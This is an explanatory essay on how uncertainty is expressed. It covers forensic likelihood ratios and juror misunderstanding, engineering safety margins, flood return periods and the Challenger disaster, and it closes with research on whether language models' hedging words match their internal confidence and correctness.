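An appeal court in Washington, DC, faced that problem in 2004. A robbery victim had identified a boy from photographs and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. No other evidence connected him with the crime. The court overturned the finding of guilt, partly because Simon and Mahan's survey suggested that few judges, if any, would convict at an 80% probability of guilt. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority may well have reached the right result, but it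 compared the witness's certainty with a probability of guilt. Her certainty would match the probability that she was right only if witnesses who say "eight out of ten" are right about 80% of the time.

### What an expert can and can't say

A standard of proof applies to all the evidence together, and a forensic scientist usually knows only part of it. Someone who compares DNA samples can estimate how many people share a profile, but generally has no special knowledge of whether the defendant was abroad on the night of the crime. Under the European guideline on forensic reports, as summarised by NIST (the US standards agency), experts therefore assess the value of their findings without giving an opinion on which side's account is true.

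They do this with a **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability of the findings if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if its rival is true. The court's task is then to combine that ratio with everything else it knows. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds in favour of the hypothesis before the finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

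In an invented case, a burglar leaves a trace of DNA on a window in a town of 100,000 adults. The trace gives a partial profile that fits 1 person in 1,000. Police have no suspect, but they search an old database and find a local man whose DNA fits. His profile was certain to fit if he left the trace, and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting if someone else did. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000.

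If every adult in the town was equally likely to be the burglar, the prior odds that this man did it were 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 99,999, or about 1 to 100, so he is still about 99% likely to be innocent. Counting people gives the same answer, since about 100 other adults in the town have a profile that fits. But suppose the burglar used a key, and only ten people, including him, had one. The DNA evidence would be exactly as strong, but it would turn prior odds of 1 to 9 into posterior odds of 1,000 to 9, a probability of about 99% that he is the burglar.

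Suppose 100,000 people could have left the DNA found at a crime scene, and 1 in 1,000 of them would match it. A prosecutor who tells the jury that a matching defendant has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent commits the **prosecutor's fallacy**, which treats the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The **defence attorney's fallacy** is to dismiss the DNA because 100 other people match too, even though it has narrowed the field from 100,000 people to about 100.

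People who work in the courts also sometimes accept the prosecutor's fallacy. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a review of 17 papers, describes a study in which participants judged excerpts from real trials. Criminal-justice professionals accepted statements containing the fallacy 15% of the time, and students of forensic medicine accepted them 69% of the time.

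### From "match" to "strong support"

Forensic experts traditionally told courts that two samples were a "match", or that one was "consistent with" the other. In 2009 the US National Research Council criticised them for using such terms without agreeing on what they meant. "Match" also doesn't show how rare the shared features are, since it can describe a common shoe size as well as a rare DNA profile. And it reduces measurements that vary by degrees to a yes or no. Two pairs of glass fragments that differ by almost the same amount are reported differently if one pair falls just inside the laboratory's limit for a match and the other just outside it.

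Saying that a print "could have come from" a shoe is no better, because the same is true of every shoe with the same sole. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) warn in *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* that such ambiguous wording has contributed to miscarriages of justice.

The phrase "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty" has no agreed threshold and leaves out the rival hypothesis. It sounds like a standard of proof, and a juror could easily take it to mean that science has settled the question. In 2016 the US Justice Department told its forensic examiners to stop using the phrase unless a judge or the law required it.

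The European guideline replaces such phrases with a scale for likelihood ratios. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to introduce this approach in nearly sixty laboratories. Morrison and colleagues give examples of two sets of wording based on the guideline.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the second | The findings are... if the first is true |
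|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | No support for either | About equally probable |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | Far more probable |
| 1 million or more | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable |

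The burglary evidence, with a ratio of 1,000, would be described as "strong support" for the hypothesis that the man left the trace. A juror who heard only those words could hardly guess that he was probably innocent. The wording in the last column is clumsier, but it keeps the statement about the findings. Morrison and colleagues argue that "support" wording doesn't express a likelihood ratio, and that the boundaries between the terms are arbitrary.

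Under the guideline, experts are supposed to settle on a number first and then look up the word that matches it. For DNA, the number can come from population data. In other fields it often comes from the examiner's own judgment, which may be poor. When handwriting examiners estimated how common various features were, their estimates were off by an average of 20 percentage points.

American DNA laboratories have moved towards reporting numbers. Guidance from SWGDAM (2025), the working group that advises them, requires reports to give the numerical ratio unless the result rules a person out.

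### When "weak support" backfires

Outside court, researchers test probability scales by asking readers what number a word conveys. Experiments with jurors can also measure how far a statement changes someone's mind. Researchers ask participants for the odds of guilt before and after the expert's evidence, then divide the later odds by the earlier odds to get each participant's effective likelihood ratio. A juror whose odds rise from 1:2 to 3:1 has treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 6.

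Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert's evidence pointed to the defendant. According to Perkins, in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, which draws on a talk by Martire, the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000. The expert expressed this either as a number or as a phrase from a British scale, running from "weak or limited" to "very strong" support.

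Participants who read the number 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, but those who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt thought him less likely to be guilty. Martire and colleagues call this the **weak evidence effect**. In a second experiment, with 411 people, the effect appeared again for evidence of guilt but not for evidence of innocence. Participants also treated the much higher ratios of 450 and 495,000 as about equally incriminating.

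Morrison and colleagues report a later study by Martire's group in which 64% of people reversed the evidence in this way when given the phrase alone. The share was 32% when the whole scale appeared beside the phrase, and 13% when people were given only the number. An expert who has to use the word "weak" would therefore do well to show the scale or give the ratio.

People may be drawing a reasonable inference about the speaker. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, point out that listeners allow for a speaker's motives, such as a car dealer's wish to make a sale. Jurors presumably expect the prosecution to present its best evidence, so if what it presents is "weak", they may conclude that it has nothing better. That inference is still a mistake if the expert is independent and would have reported the finding whichever side it helped.

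### DNA, shoeprints and three kinds of statement

In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) asked 541 American adults to judge a man accused of sexual assault. He had been near the scene, but the victim couldn't identify him and he had a plausible alibi. At first the forensic test was inconclusive, and 3.6% voted guilty. Participants then learned that either his DNA or his shoe was consistent with a trace in the victim's bathroom.

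The expert expressed the strength of this evidence as a match probability ("one in one hundred people"), as a likelihood ratio ("one hundred times more likely if…") or in words ("moderate support"). The stronger version used "million" instead of "hundred" and "very strong" instead of "moderate".

After the DNA evidence, 24.1% voted to convict, compared with 9.9% after the shoeprint, although the experts had given the same figures. Stronger evidence led to more convictions only when the expert used a match probability. Estimates of the odds of guilt rose with the strength of the DNA evidence in every format, but with the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert used a match probability.

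People gave the evidence far less weight than the stated figures implied. On a scale that went up in tenfold steps, they treated a one-in-a-million finding roughly as if its likelihood ratio were 100. That may be sensible, because the expert's figure covered only coincidence, and laboratories also make mistakes. If there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a laboratory would wrongly report a match for an innocent man, the likelihood ratio for the reported match can't exceed 1,000, however rare the profile is. Thompson and Newman used each participant's estimates of the chances of coincidence, laboratory error and planted evidence to calculate how much weight that person should have given the report. By this measure, people gave DNA about the right weight and shoeprints too little.

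But the result depended on how people answered. Those who had to come up with a number for the odds, instead of ticking a box on the scale, barely changed their odds. Their median effective ratio was 1.5, whereas their own estimates of error implied about 98.

Participants rated their understanding at 6 out of 7 on average, yet 64% accepted at least one of two statements that misstated the strength of the evidence as the probability that the trace came from the defendant. The share was 86% among those who had read a likelihood ratio, 78% among those who had read a match probability and 26% among those who had read a description in words. The gap may overstate the advantage of words, because the false statements contained numbers and closely resembled the numerical testimony. Some people may have ticked them because they looked familiar.

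### Why there is still no best format

Morrison and colleagues found no format that consistently led people to update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. In most of the studies that measured it, the effective likelihood ratio, meaning the one implied by how far people changed their beliefs, was much weaker than the stated one. When the stated ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often less than ten. People showed the weak evidence effect more often when the evidence was put in words, though numbers seemed to lead to the prosecutor's fallacy more often. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the research doesn't show which format is best, largely because nearly all the studies were designed to answer other questions.

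Some of the studies limited what participants could express. A person who answers in whole percentages between 1% and 99% can move at most from odds of 1:99 to 99:1, an effective likelihood ratio of 9,801, so someone who fully believed a ratio of a million couldn't show it. A scale with tenfold steps allows larger changes, but people may pick a box near the top without thinking about the number beside it.

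Other studies asked participants the wrong question. In seven of the papers, the expert's evidence concerned who had left a trace, but participants gave the probability of guilt. A juror can accept that the DNA is the defendant's and still think he visited the house innocently. If that juror's estimate of guilt changed only slightly, this would count as a failure to understand the ratio, as would a small change by a juror with good reason to distrust shoeprint analysis.

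Starting odds can also hide a mistake. If a participant thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely and then hears a likelihood ratio of 30, the correct answer under Bayes' rule is "30 to 1". A participant who commits the prosecutor's fallacy, treating the likelihood ratio as the odds of guilt, gives the same answer, because multiplying by even odds leaves the ratio unchanged.

Explaining the ratio helped little in the one study in the review that tested it. Thompson and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of an expert testifying about a voice recording. Among those who heard an explanation, 7 of 232 updated correctly, compared with 2 of 272 among those who didn't. These counts leave out apparently correct answers from people who had started at even odds. The explanation itself may have contributed to the result, because its first worked example began with even odds, which made the fallacy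 look right.

Morrison and colleagues want future experiments to focus on numerical ratios, with or without accompanying words, and to explain the actual figure in the case. They also want each participant to give odds both before and after the evidence, in a case where the starting odds are low. None of the 17 papers tested the "much more probable if" wording, and none measured what happens when jurors decide together, as they do in a real trial.

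## How do engineers state and allow for uncertainty?

The engineers who design a lift can't know exactly how strong each piece of steel will be or how many people will squeeze in, so they make the lift stronger than it should ever need to be. Passengers see only a plate marked "8 persons, 630 kg". Unlike jurors hearing an expert witness, they don't have to decide how much the engineers' doubt should count, because the design already allows for it.

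Engineers put numbers on their uncertainty mostly for other engineers, in design codes, calibration certificates and safety analyses. One of the few such numbers that reach the public is the "100-year flood", which many people misunderstand.

### Margins in a structure

The simplest way engineers allow for uncertainty is with a **safety factor**, which is the load a part can carry divided by the load it is meant to carry. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, gives the example of a bridge. Its builders want it to carry a certain load without any beam cracking or bending permanently, and may choose materials that would stand up under three times that load. The extra strength allows for unexpected loads and hidden flaws.

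A single safety factor treats every source of doubt alike. Many modern structural codes use separate **load and resistance factors** instead. Engineers multiply each type of load by its own factor and count on only part of the calculated strength. For a steel rod that holds up a walkway, a common American rule is:

1.2 × weight of the walkway + 1.6 × weight of the people ≤ 0.9 × strength of the rod

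If the rod has to hold 2 tonnes of walkway and 3 tonnes of people, the left side is 7.2 tonnes. The rod therefore needs a calculated strength of 8 tonnes (7.2 ÷ 0.9), or 1.6 times the expected load of 5 tonnes. If it has to hold 4 tonnes of walkway and 1 tonne of people, the total is still 5 tonnes, but a strength of 7.1 tonnes is enough. Engineers can calculate the weight of a walkway more accurately than they can predict the size of a crowd, so they add a smaller margin for it.

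The real margin is often larger, because codes require designing for heavier crowds than most walkways ever carry and most steel is stronger than its specified minimum. Pedestrians aren't told about this margin and see at most a load limit, which looks like a plain fact but depends on a judgment about acceptable risk. Leaving that judgment to engineers makes sense here, since pedestrians can't inspect the steel and all want the same thing from the walkway.

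### What "plus or minus" means

Engineers have to state the uncertainty in any measurement that someone else needs to use. Laboratories around the world do this according to the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, published as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by JCGM, a joint committee of international scientific and standards organisations.

The mechanic in the first section measured a car battery at 12.1 volts, give or take 0.1. To report that reading under the Guide, the mechanic would first express each source of error as a **standard uncertainty**, which is a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. Say the average of several readings has a standard uncertainty of 0.03 volts, and the meter's calibration adds another of 0.04 volts. If the two errors are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel, so the mechanic combines them by adding their squares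 and taking the square root:

√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 volts

The mechanic then multiplies this by a **coverage factor**, usually between 2 and 3, to get a range more likely to contain the true value. ISOBudgets' *What is Expanded Uncertainty* says laboratories typically use a factor of 2, which gives about 95% confidence if the errors follow a bell curve. Here a factor of 2 gives 0.10 volts, so the full result is "12.10 ± 0.10 volts, with a coverage factor of 2 and a level of confidence of about 95%".

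Without the second half of that sentence, "± 0.10" is ambiguous. If 0.10 were the standard uncertainty, the range would have only about a 68% chance of containing the true voltage. With a coverage factor of 3, the chance would be above 99%. The Guide discourages "±" for a standard uncertainty because readers expect the sign to mark a range with high confidence. On an engineering drawing, "10 ± 0.1 mm" instead gives a tolerance, which is how much the manufactured part may differ from 10 mm.

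The Guide lets laboratories use judgment as well as statistics. It calls an uncertainty estimate based on repeated readings Type A and one based on other information, such as a certificate or past experience, Type B. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a British guide for laboratories, has a procedure for each. Laboratories try to include any weakness in these estimates in the range itself, whereas intelligence analysts would rate their confidence separately. For example, if most of the uncertainty comes from a handful of readings, laboratories widen the range by using a larger coverage factor.

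An inspector can turn this stated uncertainty back into a hidden margin. If a battery must supply at least 12.0 volts, the inspector might pass only those that measure 12.1 or more. The customer learns that the battery passed, but not how uncertain the measurement was.

### When "probable" means one in a thousand

Aircraft engineers classify failures by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. The table gives the classes in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft. All the limits are approximate.

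| Term | Average probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Major, possibly including injuries |
| Extremely remote | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | Hazardous, such as a few serious injuries or deaths |
| Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | Catastrophic, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft |

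People who took Kucharski's online quiz put "probable" at 71%, so the first row would badly mislead a passenger. The word makes more sense over an aircraft's whole life. The FAA also defines a "probable" failure as one that engineers expect to happen at least once to each aircraft of a given type. If an aircraft flies for 60,000 hours, a failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour will happen about six times. By contrast, 1,000 such aircraft would fly 60 million hours, and a failure with a 1 in a billion chance per hour would have only about a 6% chance of ever happening to any of them.

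The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the development of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that the chance of a severe accident was about one in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That made the target for systems one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the target equally among them.

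Since the 100 was an assumption made for convenience, the result is less exact than it looks. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for the two rarest classes. A design also fails to meet the standard, whatever its calculated probability, if experience shows that an "extremely improbable" failure can happen. Engineers must assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however reliable it seems, and design the aircraft so that this doesn't cause a catastrophe. A backup system can therefore save the aircraft even when the engineers' estimate for the main one was wrong, provided the same fault doesn't disable both.

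Whether a design passes can depend on the unit of time used to state its risk. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and would cause a crash on one flight in 200 million. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk is one in 2 billion per hour, which is within the limit of one in a billion. But cruising for nine hours first doesn't make the landing any safer, so the FAA has engineers treat the risk per flight as if it applied to a single hour. That gives one in 200 million, five times the limit.

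Passengers face the same problem when they compare accident rates. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that these may be given per million flights, departures or flight hours. It prefers hours because time exposed to a risk relates best to people's lives. But if a danger occurs only during landing, someone who takes ten one-hour flights faces it ten times as often as someone who takes one ten-hour flight.

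### The 100-year flood

A "100-year flood" is a flood so large that a place has a 1% chance of having one at least that size in any given year. Engineers call the 100 years its return period and use it to decide how large to make drains and how high to build flood banks, but people can take it to mean that such floods come 100 years apart. Polatel, an engineer with the US Army Corps of Engineers, has repeatedly heard people in Florida react to a "500-year" storm by saying that they are "good for another 499 years" (Polatel, 2026).

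The chance of at least one 100-year flood during a 30-year mortgage is easiest to find by working out the chance of having none. Each year has a 99% chance of passing without one. If the years are independent and the risk doesn't change, the chance of 30 such years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times:

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 1 − 0.74 = 26%

The chance of at least one "100-year flood" in 30 years is slightly below 30%, because some 30-year periods have more than one. Over 100 years the chance is 63%, so more than a third of 100-year periods have no such flood. The label applies to a single place, so among 1,000 towns on different rivers, about ten would have a "100-year flood" in an average year. People who see these floods on the news may wrongly conclude that the engineers have miscalculated.

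The label "500-year flood" doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Polatel points out that floods in many places come in clusters and that a warming climate and new buildings change the risk. The records are also short. If a river gauge has only 40 years of data when it records a "500-year" flood, adding that flood to the data might turn it into a 200- or 300-year flood.

A yearly percentage avoids some of the confusion. The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes experiments by Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn about an imaginary creek. They showed 243 students a picture with flood levels labelled by return period, by yearly percentage or only by the letters A, B and C. Some students read that a flood had last reached the 10-year level (labelled 10% or A in the other versions) one year before, and others read that it had last done so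 ten years before. All the students then marked on a line how likely another such flood was.

Students who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if the last one was ten years ago, as if another were due. Those who saw only letters thought it was more likely if the last one was recent. Students who saw percentages were least prone to either error. A second experiment, with 803 people online, showed the same pattern. People who saw percentages still overestimated the risk, but by less than the others did, and they were not significantly less concerned about it.

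It is less clear whether the 30-year figure works better than the yearly one. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people perceived more danger when they read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over one year. This doesn't show that they understood the risk better. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, asked residents of a flood-prone community about a "100-year flood", a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years and a flood map. The descriptions that residents understood did not necessarily persuade them that they needed protection, and the 26% wording had potential problems.

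A more alarming figure also doesn't always make people willing to pay for protection. Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, asked 331 people what they would pay to insure an imaginary $300,000 house with a 1% yearly chance of $75,000 in flood damage, an average loss of $62.50 a month. People given the 30-year probability offered more than those given the yearly one only when they also received vivid information, including a reminder of a destructive hurricane season. That combination may sell insurance, but the higher offers don't show that people understood the probability any better.

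Other results support stating risk over a longer period. In online experiments, people repeatedly decided whether to insure a house, with a small chance of playing for real money. Those who saw the risk as 26% over 30 years bought insurance more often than those who saw it as 1% a year. The difference lasted through 15 rounds.

Polatel would keep return periods for design work and tell residents that they have "about a 1 in 4 chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage", along with what a flood would do to their street. PreventionWeb's *USA* offers some support for both ideas. It reports that internal testing at FEMA, the US disaster agency, favoured a percentage over a stated period, and that people in a University of Chicago survey responded more to the damage a flood might do than to its likelihood. The 30-year figure suits someone buying a house but not someone renting for a year, who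 needs the yearly one.

### Challenger and the "safety factor of three"

People within an engineering programme can also misjudge its risks. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, asked people in the shuttle programme how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman noted that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

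Estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, varied just as widely.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers therefore disagreed among themselves by a factor of at least 100, so the dispute wasn't simply between cautious engineers and optimistic managers.

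The shuttle's own record was too short to settle the matter. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and even if the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79% (0.99²⁴). Other rockets gave a better guide. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The shuttles flew 135 missions before they retired in 2011 and lost two crews, or about one in every 68 missions.

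Officials also misused the idea of a safety factor. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a sealing ring by one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

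The engines' margins shrank in a similar way. The original rule was that two sample engines had to run for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to approve. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts, and then limited one set of turbine blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, even though inspectors had already found cracks at that point. Defenders of the limit pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed.

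### What hidden margins cost

NASA's managers knew that a margin existed, and each successful flight seemed to confirm that they could use some of it. A driver who safely takes a 12-tonne lorry over a bridge with a 10-tonne limit likewise has some reason to think the limit is too cautious. But the next bridge may have the same limit and little strength to spare because its steel has rusted. Weather forecasters face a similar problem when too many false alarms lead people to ignore their warnings.

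Margins can also multiply without anyone noticing. If a client overstates the expected crowd by 20% to be safe, the architect adds another 20% and the engineer then applies a factor of 1.6, the walkway ends up 2.3 times as strong as it needs to be for the real crowd, and the client pays for extra steel that nobody decided was needed. It is more dangerous when each of them leaves out an allowance because they assume someone else has included it.

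A hidden margin also suits some users better than others. Someone crossing a roof terrace only needs to know that it is safe, but an owner who wants to install a heavy water tank needs to know what loads the engineer allowed for. Telling everyone the true strength is also risky, because a driver who knows that a bridge can hold 16 tonnes may set off with 15. Engineers can instead give the public a simple limit and give owners the reasons for it: "The limit is 3 tonnes. The extra strength is for overcrowding, flaws and rust, so don't plan to use it."

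## Do AI models' expressions of doubt match how sure they are?

The hedges in a large language model's answers are a poor guide to how consistently it would repeat those answers, and only a rough guide to whether they are right. This is true even though the models behind AI assistants assign roughly the same numbers to probability words as people do. A user who reads "it's likely that your battery is failing" also can't see the basis for "likely", whereas an engineer's colleague can check where the 0.1 in "± 0.1 volts" came from.

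A model's wording may not match how sure it is. Suppose a model says the battery is "likely" failing and defines "likely" as 70%, much as a person would. Asked ten more times, it answers every time that the battery is failing. Its **internal confidence**, usually estimated from how consistently it gives the same answer, is then close to 100%, so "likely" understates it. "Certainly" would have been a **faithful expression**, meaning wording that matches the internal confidence, but it would have been wrong if the battery was sound.

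### What number models put on a word

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked ten times what probability each one conveys. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as the people in Mosteller and Youtz's collection of studies. The gap was widest for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed with one another most about that word, which has two senses for human readers too.

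Except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", the models generally assign somewhat higher probabilities to the expressions than people do. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore imagine a smaller risk than the probability the model assigns to that word. The models' probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" are also more symmetrical, adding up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

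In a second test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it sometimes made them badly wrong. In one trial, the small model GPT-OSS-20B put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the question's wording would occur in ordinary text.

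These tests used words on their own. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belém and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but much less.

Newer models have replaced the ones tested. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for general capability, GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Claude Opus 5.5 further down. In the two-way test, larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same developer, so the newest models may well do at least as well as GPT-5.5.

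### Why another study reached the opposite verdict

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that models use probability words substantially differently from people. They had models answer questions with known answers, using hedges from a list, and then calculated the probability for each hedge that best predicted whether the answers were right. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions.

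| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value that best fits GPT-4o's results |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Confident | 90% | 84% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models in the other study, where its two-way error was only 7 points, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. Petridis and colleagues tested what probabilities models assign to phrases like "very likely", while Duan and colleagues tested how often models are right when they use such phrases. A mechanic might define "very likely" as 85% and still be right only a third of the time when using it.

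The individual values in the table are uncertain. Duan and colleagues fitted them to 300 questions per subject, and models use some phrases rarely, so the zero for "likely" may come from a few wrong answers. Their method also pulls the values of similarly spelt phrases together, which could move the value for "likely" towards that of "unlikely". It is safer to conclude that GPT-4o's hedges did not rank in the order their wording suggests, since "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "very likely". The models in the study, including GPT-4o, are now old.

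### Estimating internal confidence by asking again

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random from several candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers use this variation to estimate the model's internal confidence. They take one answer, ask the model the same question several more times in fresh conversations, and have another model check which new answers contradict the first. If 3 out of 10 do, the estimated internal confidence is 70%.

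A model asked the same question in separate conversations can't copy its earlier answers, but it may still be consistently wrong. A model that has learned a false date will give it every time and score 100% for consistency. This score also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence, which is what intelligence analysts mean by confidence.

To score faithfulness, researchers compare a model's internal confidence in each answer with how certain the answer sounds to a reader. They subtract the gap from 1 and average the results so that each level of internal confidence counts equally. Perfectly faithful wording scores 1. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its score for each answer equals its internal confidence, and equally weighted confidence levels from 0 to 1 average 0.5.

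Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on trivia questions for how well their expressed doubt matched their actual uncertainty. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. They added hedges, but mostly not to the answers that were unstable.

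### Hedges that barely differ from one another

That score depends on what hedges mean to people. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was 90% would look unfaithful, but users or software could learn to translate its hedges.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such a code in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it. They then tested how well that average predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

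The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on questions from a different set. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points to 26. Someone who had learned what "I think" meant in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would therefore often misread it in its answers to another kind.

The hedges also differed little from one another within a task. GPT-5's hedges typically varied by 16% of their average. If that average were 75%, a typical hedge would be about 12 points away from it, although the internal confidence behind individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 100%. Across all 13 models, the variation was between 8% and 29%.

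Most models' hedges seemed to keep a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For models like these, the presence or absence of a hedge is a more dependable signal than the choice of hedge.

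Larger models used hedges more consistently across tasks, but didn't distinguish between hedges any better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors and, along with Gemini 3 Flash, the least variation between hedges. Its consistency is less impressive than it looks, because hedges that all mean much the same can't change much in meaning from one task to the next.

Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this instruction makes models' hedges better match how people interpret them, but in all four models the hedges became even harder to tell apart.

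The models in this study had to answer briefly and use no more than one hedge per sentence, so they may hedge differently in ordinary conversation. Newer models have also replaced the best of them. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the new model scores 53 for general capability, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the gain came from fewer false statements, but the score doesn't show whether the new model's hedges are any more distinct.

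### Whether doubt tracks correctness

A hedge that doesn't match how sure the model is may still be useful if it tends to appear with wrong answers. Duan and colleagues tested this by giving each hedge a value for how confident people take it to be. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, which scored 0.41, where chance is 0.5. Its right answers tended to be worded slightly less confidently than its wrong ones. Fitting the values to GPT-4o's own results raised the score to about 0.6, which is still weak.

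The published results for the newest models are mostly about abstention, or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to score accuracy separately from **hallucinations**, or plausible but false statements. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that this Google model had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

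The meaning of 4.2% depends on which questions it is a percentage of. If a model answers 450 out of 1,000 questions correctly, 4.2% of all questions would be 42 false answers, while 4.2% of the questions it failed to answer correctly would be 23. Either way, the model abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

A model can know more than other models and still guess more often than they do. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in November 2026, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis.

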